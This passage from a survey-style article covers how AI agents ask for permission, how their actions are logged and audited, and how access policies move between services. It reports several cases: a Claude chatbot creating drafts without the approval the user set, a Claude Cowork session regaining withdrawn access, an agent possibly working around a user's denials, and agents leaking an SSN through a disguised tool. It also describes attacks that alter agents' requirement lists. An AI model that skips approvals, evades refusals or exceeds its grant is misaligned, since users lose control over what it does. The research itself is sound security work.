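A real product would also have to work out which consequences each tool can have. Yan did this by hand for the simulated day. In a separate test, a language model labeled 120 tools by their possible consequences, and many of the tools were deliberately difficult. A simulated "never" rule based on those labels failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. When the system referred low-confidence cases to the user, misses fell to 11 percent, but needless interruptions rose to 7 percent.

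The four categories would give the traveller only limited help. In the simulation, "search your inbox for those trip confirmations" belonged to none of them and ran automatically, so the categories would not have addressed her main worry. If a product counted her email as private information, one rule would cover both the hotel invoice and her medical results. Choosing "never" would then block the expense report, so she would probably choose "ask" as well.

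### What programmers see of their agents

People with more technical knowledge might do better. Between June and August 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents. They then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026).

Practitioners learn what an agent does mainly from its visible output. In the survey, 73.9 percent reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0 percent checked its logs or displayed reasoning. Practitioners know much less about how the agent decides when to ask, where their data goes, and what helper agents do in the background. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Survey respondents were more confident, and 73.0 percent said they fully understood their agents. Yet 62.6 percent sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it reported.

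Checking an agent's output reveals unwanted changes better than unwanted reading. A programmer can see that an agent has edited the wrong file, but the traveller's finished expense report may look the same whether the assistant read 12 emails or all 8,000. Only 26.2 percent of respondents watched which files their agent read.

Almost all of them (98.1 percent) were also more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But 58.9 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 61.7 percent ruled out sensitive data. These answers are compatible if people were thinking of source code when they answered about reading, but they conflict in the traveller's case, because the expense assistant needs read-only access to personal email.

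Most practitioners (67.3 percent) were less likely to grant a permission request that didn't fit the task. But an agent can do unwanted things with the access it already has. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project and gave it access to the whole workspace, and the agent changed other projects too.

### What a click on "Allow" records

Nearly half of respondents (47.7 percent) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

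In interviews, one practitioner described seeing similar requests so often that they eventually "stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of having a faster tool. Interviewees were more careful with unexpected requests and requests to write files, and more careful at work than on personal projects.

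The same person may therefore allow a request on a busy afternoon and refuse it the next morning. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that a system should not treat it as proof that the user wants the same answer in future. This is a problem for any system that learns from past clicks. Wu and colleagues trained their predictor on answers to a vignette survey, where people had time to think. A product trained on the traveller's clicks as she hurried to file her report before a flight might treat her approvals as a general willingness to share her mailbox.

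Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee denied several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Suppose the traveller denies the assistant access to her card statement because she doesn't want it looking through her spending. If it then finds the same charges in her bank's notification emails, it has followed the wording of the denial but still looked through her spending. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to say whether they are ruling out one action or the whole approach.

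The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, and these findings describe what the volunteers said they do. Practitioners with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to respond. Their experience is still useful for thinking about the traveller, who would have less technical knowledge.

### Five products and their settings

Michael and Roesner tested whether five commercial agents follow the permission choices people make: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (which works with files on a computer), OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the chat and agent modes of ChatGPT. For each one, they set up a clean account or machine, granted a few permissions and gave the agent tasks that needed them. They repeated this under every available setting, then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent had lost access.

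The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. When Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, Claude sometimes created one without asking. The browser's log showed that the request carried the tag `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log and the lack of an approval request are stronger evidence that Claude skipped the approval step. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026, and the only way they found to prevent it was to block the tool.

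An unwanted draft does little harm because nobody receives it. The larger problem is that a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked, and would not know that a model sometimes answered for her.

In Claude Cowork, users could not withdraw an agent's access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and regained its access if someone reopened it. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end that access permanently only by using the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

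Codex handled automated approval more openly. It had a visible setting for review by a model, which was off by default and could be turned off again at any time. But the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let the model approve file searches and still decide about email herself. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings and used Gmail freely. In chat mode, ChatGPT refused to send an email that imitated a prompt injection, so the automated check there was stricter than the user's own approval.

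Research prototypes are often worse at letting people change their minds. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those six allowed changes only between sessions.

Michael and Roesner reported the unannounced approvals to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. Their paper does not mention a fix, and they caution that commercial agents change quickly, so the current versions may behave differently. Anthropic has since made a related change to Claude Code, which was not one of the five agents they studied. According to *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026), from 14 August a model reviews most routine actions in "auto mode" instead of users on the Pro, Max and Team plans having to approve them. Unlike the approvals in the Claude chatbot, this is a documented setting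 that users can turn off.

### Wording, grouping and timing

A request should describe what an action will do, as the `setup.py` example shows, but clear wording is not enough. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions that included the data, the recipient or the amount, and those who approved each action individually still allowed about 40 percent of the overreach. The descriptions left out whether the user had asked for the action, which Salerno and colleagues found people care about. A prompt could include this information: "You asked for an expense report. Reading this thread may not be part of that."

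This might not help much. The automated review group approved 46 percent of the overreach even though Yan had told them that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of. A specific warning on each prompt might work better than one general explanation at the start, but the experiment didn't test this.

Salerno and colleagues also propose that prompts show whether the user can undo an action. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. This would suit moving a newsletter to the trash, but not reading, which nobody can undo.

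Grouping requests broadly means fewer questions, but one answer may not fit everything in the group. Yan gave participants two examples for each category before they wrote their rules. In 66 of 140 cases they answered the two differently, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. Narrower groups might let more people commit to an answer. For example, the traveller could easily choose "allow" for receipts from one airline, though hardly for all private information.

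A system could build such groups from her answers. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. Yan proposes that after repeated approvals for one recipient, a system could suggest a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients.

Janus, a framework that Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues released in July 2026, is designed to compare approaches like these on security and usability. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the team used it to evaluate six designs for a "permission assistant", a program that helps users manage what an agent may do. The team built these designs to represent different approaches, so the comparison does not rank existing products. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan describes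 tests with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case could fail to fit a later one. Simulated users make it practical to try many designs on the same tasks, but they are a poor way to find out when real people stop reading.

Yan sees repeated approvals as possible evidence for a narrower rule, while Salerno and colleagues warn that they may only reflect fatigue. Asking the user to confirm the suggested rule only partly solves this problem. If she has been clicking "Allow" without reading, she may confirm the rule the same way, and its effects will last longer than those of a single approval. She would at least need an easy way to see the rule later and withdraw it.

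A person can judge a whole plan before the assistant starts, or each step as it comes. The rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people do think about a plan before approving it. But a plan for the expense report can't mention the colleague's thread, because the assistant hasn't found it yet. Confirming only at the end would be too late for access to email, because the assistant would already have read it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

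An approval can also go out of date before the agent uses it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the user's approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. For example, the traveller might approve sending the report to her manager, and someone might change the address in the form before the assistant submits it. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the authority again when the action takes effect. This catches such cases, and the assistant asks her again only if something has changed.

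The studies' results conflict most on whether people should approve individual actions. In Yan's experiment, approving each action blocked the most overreach, but in Anthropic's test people missed most of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants read a few plain sentences about ordinary errands, while Anthropic's testers read technical commands in sessions that could exceed 50 prompts. Individual approval may work well for rare, easily understood requests and badly for a steady stream of technical ones.

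Automated review can also fail. Yan cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. In the simulated day, the model flagged all seven cases of overreach, but people approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but it would also have prevented the booking of the ride to the airport.

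## Checking the policy and what was done under it

Two weeks after the assistant files the Lisbon report, the traveller notices that it also opened an invoice from a private weekend in Porto. An auditor has to ask separately whether her policy allows the assistant to read that invoice, whether the mail service followed the policy, and whether she wanted the assistant to read it, because the last answer can be no even when the other two are yes. Answering the first question requires only the policy, the second also requires a record of events, and the third requires some knowledge of what the traveller meant.

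### Asking a solver what a policy allows

Formal policies can be hard to read even when they are short. For example, an AWS policy might have one rule that lets everyone read every file and another that denies everyone access to files outside two folders. A reader has to combine the rules to see that everyone can read only the files in those two folders.

A solver does the combining. It is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, and Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, describe how to turn an AWS policy into such a formula. Each request has four parts: who is asking, what they want to do, which resource they want, and circumstances such as the time. The policy grants a request if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. With allow rules a₁, a₂ and so on, and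 deny rules d₁, d₂ and so on, the policy P is

P = (a₁ or a₂ or …) and not (d₁ or d₂ or …).

Suppose the traveller's employer keeps messages about the trip in a shared folder with these two rules:

```
allow reading a message in "Lisbon expenses"
  if   the reader is on the project team

deny reading a message in "Lisbon expenses"
  if   the reader is a contractor
```

To check whether anyone outside the company can read these messages, software turns the rules into a formula and adds three conditions: the operation is reading, the message is in that folder, and the reader has no company account. A solver then looks for a request that satisfies the formula and all three conditions. Here it finds one, from a client's employee who is on the project team but is not a contractor. Whoever wrote the policy had considered contractors but overlooked the client's employees.

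If the author changes the second rule to deny anyone without a company account, the solver reports that no such request exists. This proof covers even requests that nobody has made yet. But it relies on the facts the policy uses, so a consultant with a company account counts as an insider. It also doesn't cover a colleague who reads a message and forwards it to a friend.

The same method compares two versions of a policy. The solver searches for a request that only the old version allows, and then for one that only the new version allows.

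| Requests only the old version allows | Requests only the new version allows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The versions are equivalent |
| Some | None | The new version is stricter |
| None | Some | The new version is more permissive |
| Some | Some | Neither is stricter |

The change in the last row is easy to mistake for a tightening. If the traveller replaces her date range with her list of senders, the assistant gets 60 messages instead of 250, but it also gains access to anything those senders wrote outside the dates. The solver can show her one message the assistant would gain and one it would lose.

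### Why a model's summary is weaker evidence

Most people would rather read a paragraph of English than query a formula, and a language model will happily write one. Vatsa and colleagues tested how much policy detail such explanations preserve. They used almost 600 AWS policies, 41 of them from AWS user forums and the rest altered versions of those. Each policy made a round trip:

1. A model explained the policy in plain language, with instructions to include enough detail for someone else to rebuild it.
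2. The same model, in a fresh session, wrote a new policy from the explanation alone.
3. A solver checked whether the new policy and the original allowed exactly the same requests.

The best model, Grok 3, produced an equivalent policy 93.7 percent of the time. The other reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, managed at least 86.4 percent, except for Claude, which scored 36.0 percent. Models without reasoning scored between 15.4 and 45.8 percent.

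The researchers also had each model explain its rebuilt policy and measured how closely that explanation resembled the first one. The reasoning models, including Claude, all scored between 90.7 and 96.0 percent. Two explanations can therefore look nearly the same when the policies differ, and a reviewer who compared only the wording would probably miss the difference.

The models did worst at deciding whether a policy allows a given request, which is the question an auditor is most likely to ask. For each policy, they judged 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models were right 59.1 to 67.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

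These results date from October 2025, and newer models may well do better. But models still make errors in the related task of writing policies, where GPT-6 Astra passed every check on only about a third of the requirements in the RAISE test. The round trip is also an imperfect measure of how good an explanation is. A model could pass by copying every file pattern into its prose, which would help a person very little, and a failure might come from the rebuilding step rather than the explanation.

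Vatsa and colleagues propose a more limited job for the model. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, first computes an exact pattern for the names of all the resources a policy allows. The pattern is usually unreadable, so a language model simplifies it. Software then scores the simplified pattern by dividing the number of names that both patterns match by the number that at least one of them matches. A score of 1 means that the two patterns match exactly the same names, among names up to a fixed length. If the score is below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. Across 746 policies from three cloud providers, the average score was 0.93. That is good enough for exploring a policy, but the researchers recommend requiring a score of 1 when security matters.

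The researchers tested the tool with 41 graduate students and software engineers. One task used a policy with several strict-looking rules and one broad rule that allowed all access. Only 25 participants correctly listed the policy's full scope from the raw text, compared with all 41 when they used the tool. In another task, two versions of a policy looked different but allowed the same access. Without the tool, 18 people correctly answered that the change added no access, compared with 39 with it. Everyone saw the raw policies first, so practice explains some of the improvement, though the researchers calculate that it is unlikely to explain most of it.

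The participants had moderate experience with AWS, and many still misread short policies, so the traveller is unlikely to do better. PolicySummarizer wouldn't help her much, because its summaries are patterns of file names. A mail service could adapt the idea by listing which senders and dates a rule covers and having a solver confirm the list.

### What to record about one email

To check whether the mail service followed the policy, an auditor needs to reconstruct each decision. Surapani and colleagues list what a log should contain, including the person's instruction, the chain of delegation, the inputs and outputs, and the rule behind each decision. Zhou and Zhang would also have it identify the version of the policy that the person approved and the version of the grant. A complete record of one read in the expense task might look like this:

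| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Number 417, 18 May 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Task | "Prepare my Lisbon expense report", typed by the traveller at 10:38 |
| Approved policy | Version 2, which the traveller approved at 10:40 |
| Grant | Version 1, valid until the assistant files the report; not withdrawn |
| Chain of delegation | Traveller → expense assistant → receipt reader (a helper agent) |
| Request | Read message 5521, from the hotel chain, dated 24 April |
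| Origin of the request | The search in record 415 returned this message |
| Matching rule | Rule 1: allow reading if the sender is the airline, the hotel chain or a listed taxi firm, and the date is between 1 March and 15 May |
| Decision | Allowed by the mail service |
| Result | Message and one attachment delivered to the receipt reader; text omitted from this log |
| Seal | Fingerprint of record 416 |

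Enforcement is deterministic, so an auditor can use this record to repeat the decision by giving the same request and version 2 of the policy to the same code. The version number matters because the traveller may have edited the rule since May.

The log also has to be complete. An auditor can compare it with the mail service's own list of delivered messages, and any delivery without a matching record suggests that a request bypassed the check. The log must also include refusals, because wrongly refusing a receipt also breaks the policy.

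If the record named only the receipt reader, the auditor would see a valid credential but could not link it to the traveller. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credential because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

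The seal makes tampering with the log detectable. Each record contains a fingerprint, a short string that software computes from the record before it. If someone alters record 416, the fingerprint computed from it no longer matches the one stored in record 417. Anyone who controlled the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the service should regularly deposit the latest one with somebody else. The assistant should not be able to edit the log, because an attacker who took over the assistant could then erase the evidence.

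A log like this is itself a privacy risk. An entry recording that the mail service refused access to a message from an oncology clinic reveals a lot, even if it doesn't quote the message. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who may read them and limiting how long the log is kept. The record above omits the invoice's text to protect privacy, but an auditor then can't see what the assistant read if the traveller later deletes the message.

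Many organisations are far from having such records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84 percent said they had visibility into how AI systems reach their data and systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Even the lower figure may be too high, because respondents were describing their own employers' controls. On the other hand, the article's commentary comes from a vice president at Illumio, a security company that may also have sponsored the survey and has an interest in making the problem look serious.

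### Checking behaviour against a privacy policy

An organisation without good records can still observe what its agents send and receive. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents AudAgent, a tool that does this on the user's own computer and compares the agent's behaviour with the privacy policy of the company behind it.

AudAgent has four language models read a company's privacy policy separately. For each type of data, they extract how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent retains the types that at least three models found. While the agent works, a local program looks for personal data in its traffic, and fixed code checks each item against the extracted rules. The code treats an email address, for example, as a kind of contact information. The user sees violations in a browser window, can have AudAgent block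 them, and can add rules in plain language.

Zheng and colleagues argue that voting makes the extraction more reliable. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, an item that three of the four models accept is correct about 94 percent of the time. They concede that independence is an idealisation, since models often share training data. For Anthropic's policy, Claude found 12 types of data and Gemini found seven, and ten passed the vote. These counts show how much the models agreed but don't measure how often they were right.

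Finding personal data in the traffic is the weaker step. On 100 prompts from one dataset, AudAgent caught 75 percent of the personal data, and 86 percent of what it flagged was correct. On 100 samples from a harder dataset, these figures fell to 52 and 64 percent. A clean report from AudAgent is therefore weak evidence that no personal data left the computer. Running AudAgent added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to a task, after a start-up time of just under four seconds.

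In one test, agents running on Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek all refused to enter a US Social Security number into a web search, although none of the four companies' privacy policies explicitly protected these numbers. Zheng and colleagues then disguised the search tool as a tool for saving files. The GPT-4o agent still refused, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents used the tool. AudAgent has a built-in rule against collecting or disclosing Social Security numbers, so it blocks such calls if it detects the number, whatever the tool is called.

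AudAgent would help less with the traveller's pharmacy receipt. It classes every purpose as either "relevant" or "irrelevant", and counts data as relevant if the agent uses it again later in the task. If the assistant attached the receipt to the expense report, the name of her medicine would count as relevant because the assistant had used it. Privacy policies are also a lenient standard, since companies write their own and usually reserve broad rights. Her own rules would protect her better if she thought of them beforehand.

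### Deriving a policy from the log

Sometimes nobody knows what the policy is, because administrators have added permissions one at a time for years. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) presents LANTERN, a tool that infers the policy from the access log. A language model writes a short program to read the log. A conventional algorithm then looks for rules that explain the recorded decisions, such as "finance staff may read finance documents", and the language model describes those rules for managers.

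The division of labour matters, because when Kumar and colleagues gave a language model the raw log and asked it for the rules directly, it did reasonably well up to about 400 entries, then deteriorated, and produced nothing at 5,000. The conventional algorithm's rules accounted for all the permissions in an invented organisation once the log had roughly 600 to 800 entries. They accounted for 80 to 89 percent in a second invented organisation, where each file had its own list of permitted users, and for 97 to 100 percent on five standard benchmark datasets.

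These percentages measure only whether the rules allow people's logged actions. A rule that allowed everything would score 100 percent, so coverage alone can't show whether the derived policy is too broad. The logs were also clean and synthetic, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

Gemini wrote the English summaries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them, giving average accuracies between 90.0 and 99.8 percent on policies of 3 to 29 rules. The lowest score was for the shortest policy, whose summary had merged two overlapping rules into one. No managers took part, so the study did not test whether people understand the summaries. The accuracy figures also warrant caution, because the round-trip results show that models can be bad at judging what a policy allows.

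A tool like LANTERN could summarise a month of records for the traveller in a few sentences about what her assistant tends to read. She might learn that it regularly opens invoices from private trips. But the tool would describe that habit as part of the policy, because it cannot distinguish what the assistant did from what it should have done.

### When every action was allowed

Here is part of a log from the expense task, under the rule in record 417. The descriptions are more detailed than a real log should be.

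| Time | Message read | Matching rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | Hotel invoice, Lisbon, 24 April | Rule 1 | Allowed |
| 10:43 | Taxi receipt, Lisbon airport to hotel | Rule 1 | Allowed |
| 10:43 | Hotel invoice for two guests, Porto, 15 March | Rule 1 | Allowed |
| 10:44 | Taxi receipt, home to hospital, 9 April | Rule 1 | Allowed |

The mail service made no mistakes. All four messages come from listed senders and fall within the dates, and a solver would confirm that the policy allows them. But the report didn't need the last two, and together they reveal a weekend away with someone and a visit to a hospital. If the traveller wanted the assistant to read only what the report required, the assistant overreached, even though the policy permitted every action in the log.

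An auditor can look for such cases by comparing the messages the assistant read with those it used. If it read all 60 messages from the listed senders and attached ten receipts, the auditor can check the other 50. Some will have an innocent explanation. If the Porto invoice had the subject line "Your invoice", the assistant may have had to open it to find out that it was for a different trip. Opening the hospital receipt is harder to excuse if its subject line already gave the date and route.

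Actions that are each allowed can also add up to more than the user permitted. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A limit of 12 emails could likewise become 24. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared count from which each helper must reserve its share before acting. Retries can also cause duplicates, because an assistant that gets no reply from the expense form may submit the report again. If both attempts carry the same identifier, the form service can recognise the duplicate, unless the assistant has changed its plan and sends something slightly different.

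A shared count can limit purchases and emails but not what someone could infer from them. In their review, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information according to its task. Checking each request separately can't detect excessive cumulative use, so for now it can be detected only in an audit afterwards.

A signature doesn't prove what the traveller wanted either. According to Surapani and colleagues, existing methods can prove that someone's key signed an authorisation, but proving that the person understood and intended a particular effect remains an open problem. The traveller approved a goal and a language model chose the steps, so better cryptography can't recover an intention she never stated. People often approve prompts out of habit, so even a recorded click on "Allow" for the Porto invoice would be limited evidence that she wanted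 the assistant to open it.

### Changing the policy and withdrawing access

A policy has to be easy to edit, because an audit is of little use if the traveller can't act on it. After seeing the Porto invoice, she might narrow the dates to the week of the Lisbon trip and have the assistant ask about anything else. She may also change employers or finish the report, and then the assistant has no reason to read her mail. Each edit should create a new version and keep the old one on record, so an auditor can judge earlier actions by the rules that applied at the time.

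Withdrawing access has limits that no interface can remove. Zhou and Zhang point out that its effect depends on how far an operation has gone. For the expense report, the possibilities are:

| What has happened | What withdrawing access prevents | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not yet read the message | The read | Nothing |
| The assistant has read it and kept a copy | Further reads | The copy, until whoever holds it deletes it |
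| The assistant has submitted the report, and the form service is still processing it | New submissions | The pending report, unless the form service cancels it |
| The finance office has received the report | New submissions | Everything the finance office has learned from it |

Sometimes nobody knows which row applies. Suppose the assistant submits the report, the connection fails, and the traveller withdraws the grant a minute later. The assistant can't try again, but the first attempt may have succeeded. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system record the uncertain submission and check its outcome with the form service.

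Delegation makes access harder to withdraw. The receipt reader may hold its own credential and a stored copy of the invoice, and it may still be working when the traveller withdraws the assistant's access. Surapani and colleagues say that making a withdrawal reach helper agents, stored data and pending requests is an unsolved problem. Even without delegation, some commercial agents have failed to enforce a withdrawal. The Claude Cowork sessions, for example, regained access to a folder when someone reopened them. A helper may also have permission from more than one person. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent authorisation remains. If the traveller's manager had separately let the receipt reader see the same invoices, it could keep reading them after the traveller withdrew her permission.

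To have existing copies deleted, she has to ask whoever holds them. She can identify the holders from the delegation and result fields in the audit log, but only if every service that passed on the invoice kept a record.

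## What a policy must keep when it moves between services

An expense report can involve several services. The assistant may pass receipts to a company that scans them, ask a colleague's agent for the hotel invoice, and send the result to an accounting service. Each has its own names for things and its own checks, but the limit the traveller set at the start has to hold in all of them.

A policy can lose restrictions at the first step of a move between services. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the approved policy specifies a summary and its recipient, Alice, but the credential contains only "may send mail", so the mail service also accepts a message to Bob.

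### The condition that the credential broke

Zhou and Zhang write the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- P is the policy that the user approved, which is to send S to Alice.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement P. Here it consists of the mail credential and the mail service's check that the credential is valid.
- E(M(P)) is everything those controls would let the agent do, whether or not it ever does it.
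- α translates these effects into the policy's terms. The mail service handles a file and an address, and α turns them into "S goes to Alice".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. In this case it has one member, S going to Alice.
- ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right.

The result depends on what the mail service checks:

| What the mail service requires | What the agent can send | Does the condition hold? | Can Alice receive S? |
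|---|---|---|---|
| A valid credential | Any document to anyone | No | Yes |
| A valid credential, and Alice as the recipient | Any document to Alice | No | Yes |
| A valid credential, Alice as the recipient, and S as the document | S to Alice | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing, because it refuses all mail from the agent | Nothing | Yes | No |

In the first row, "S goes to Bob" is on the left of the formula but not on the right. The condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, so a clean log can't show that a system meets it. The second row would let the agent send Alice a letter about the user's salary, even though it looks safer than the first.

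The last row satisfies the condition because it allows nothing, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Blocking more than the policy requires always preserves the restriction, but it also prevents useful work. The standard for translating a sentence into a rule was stricter because the sentence and the rule had to agree on what to allow as well as what to refuse. A service that claims to preserve every restriction should therefore also report how much permitted work it blocks.

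According to Zhou and Zhang, software can check the condition if three requirements are met. The policy and the descriptions of what each tool does must be in a restricted formal language, such as conditions over a fixed list of values, so that the comparison always finishes. The mapping α must include every effect a call might have. For example, if the agent writes to a mailing list that includes Alice and Bob, α must include both. The agent must also have no way around the checks, such as attaching S to a calendar invitation.

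A limit on order or quantity, such as "send S once", is harder to check because it allows the first message to Alice but not an identical second one. The software therefore has to compare whole sequences of actions.

### What has to arrive with the rule

Suppose the traveller changes mail providers in April and takes her rule with her. The rule lets the assistant read messages from listed senders, dated between 1 March and 15 May, until the assistant files the report. The move could go wrong in several ways, and each suggests something a portable policy needs.

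The new provider has to know which messages and actions the rule refers to. If the rule lists the hotel invoice as message 5521, it could refer to a message from her doctor at the new provider. "Read" may cover only the text of a message at one service and include the attachments at another. The two providers need *shared names for resources and actions*, or a reliable way to convert one provider's names to the other's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that formal policies typically rely on a well-defined set of actions, such as the calls an operating system accepts. Agents have no such set, because they combine tools as they go.

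*Conditions and conflicts must keep their meaning* too. An invoice that a hotel sends late on 15 May may arrive on 16 May. The rule covers that invoice if the provider compares sending dates, but not if the provider compares arrival dates.

Conflicts between rules can cause bigger differences. Suppose the traveller forbids the assistant to read mail from her employer's domain but allows it to read mail from one colleague there. In Amazon's AgentCore, a prohibition overrides any permission, so the assistant could not read the colleague's mail. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for controlling which agents may contact each other, in which the most specific matching rule applies. A mail service that worked the same way would let the assistant read the colleague's mail. Both methods are sensible, so the policy has to specify which one to use.

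The new provider may also have no definition of an expense report. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) shows that an agent gets less access if the receiver drops a permission it doesn't recognise, but more if it drops a restriction. A provider that skipped "until it files the report" would leave the permission open indefinitely, the same fault as in the ordinary export that Habib and colleagues tested.

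A policy needs to state what the receiving service should do when it does not understand a term. The safe default is to refuse any permission that depends on the unknown term and tell the user. Doing this for every unknown term would make many policies unusable, so the policy's author could mark terms that are harmless to skip, such as a note explaining why a rule exists.

Next, the provider needs *proof of who granted what*. If it accepts any file labelled as the traveller's policy, an attacker can submit one that grants access to the whole mailbox. South and colleagues propose a delegation token that the user signs. The token refers to her identity and the agent's, so a service can check who gave the permission and which agent received it.

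Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured how much signatures help. In their tests, one agent turned a user's request into a list of requirements for other agents, and a final agent combined their proposals into a decision. When an attacker altered the list on the way, the final decision broke a requirement 79.2% of the time if the list was unsigned and never if it was signed.

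When the assistant passes work to a helper, the helper's access must not exceed the assistant's. Under Wei and Xiong's definition, the helper's grant can include only permissions from the original grant, must keep all of its restrictions, and may add others. If every handover follows this rule and every enforcement point checks it, even a long chain of helpers can't exceed what the traveller allowed.

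Small errors can break a budget limit when one agent hands work to another. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that takes the helper's budget out of the first agent's own. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with a budget of 10 could have handed over −5 and kept 15. The developers fixed this in the next version.

A grant that looks narrower can also allow more access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing a policy preserves its earlier exclusions only if the meaning of its terms stays fixed. For example, the assistant might let a helper read mail only from "the hotel chain", which looks stricter than the full list of senders. But if the helper's service counts the chain's advertising partners as part of the chain, the helper can read messages that the assistant couldn't.

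*Expiry and revocation* have to travel with the rule as well. If the traveller's permission ends when the assistant files the report, but the scanning company's credential lasts ninety days, the company could keep fetching her mail for weeks. An expiry date is simple because it works even if the services never communicate again. Revocation requires the receiver to find out that she has withdrawn permission, and South and colleagues suggest that the token include an address where the receiver can check. A company that checked once a day could still read her mail for almost a day after she withdrew permission.

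### Tying the words to the rule

The traveller also needs *a readable form tied to the enforced form*. Otherwise her screen might still show "until 15 May" after someone has changed the formal rule to 15 August. A system could record the version she approved. It could also send a fingerprint of the rule's clauses with the rule, as Wei and Xiong propose, so that the receiver could detect a missing clause.

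Chen and colleagues linked the two forms more closely by pairing each requirement on their list with an exact quotation from the user's request and a condition that code could check. Software discarded any requirement whose quotation did not appear in the request, signed the rest, and checked the final decision against every condition. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 69.4 percent of attacked runs ended in a decision that broke a requirement. Signed lists cut that share to 9.0 percent.

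However, a genuine quotation can be paired with the wrong condition. When Chen and colleagues introduced one malicious line before the signing step, the share of bad decisions rose from 14.6 to 37.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1 to 63.9 percent for gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7 to 97.2 percent for gemma-4-12b. In each case, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. The signature couldn't reveal the error, because a signature can show only that a policy hasn't changed since someone signed it.

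Extra checks before signing blocked all of these attacks but also refused 11.1 to 45.8 percent of harmless requests, depending on the model. The checks relied on word lists that the researchers derived from the attack templates, so they would probably catch fewer real attacks.

### What a tool really does

Even a complete policy is hard to apply if the enforcement point has no information about what a tool does. The traveller may let the assistant use a receipt scanner but forbid sharing her receipts with advertisers. The call to the scanner includes the file but doesn't show where the scanner will send it.

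Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts* for this purpose. An effect contract describes what a tool may read, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change. One for the scanner might look like this:

```
receipt scanner, version 3
  reads:    the file in the request
  sends:    the file to the scanning company
  changes:  nothing outside the scanner
```

Wei and Xiong turn the idea into a formal check. Write κ(c) for the effects that the contract lists for a call c, and C for the effects that the traveller's grant permits. The enforcement point allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C. If the contract is complete, then

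what the call does ⊆ κ(c) ⊆ C,

so the call can't do anything outside the grant.

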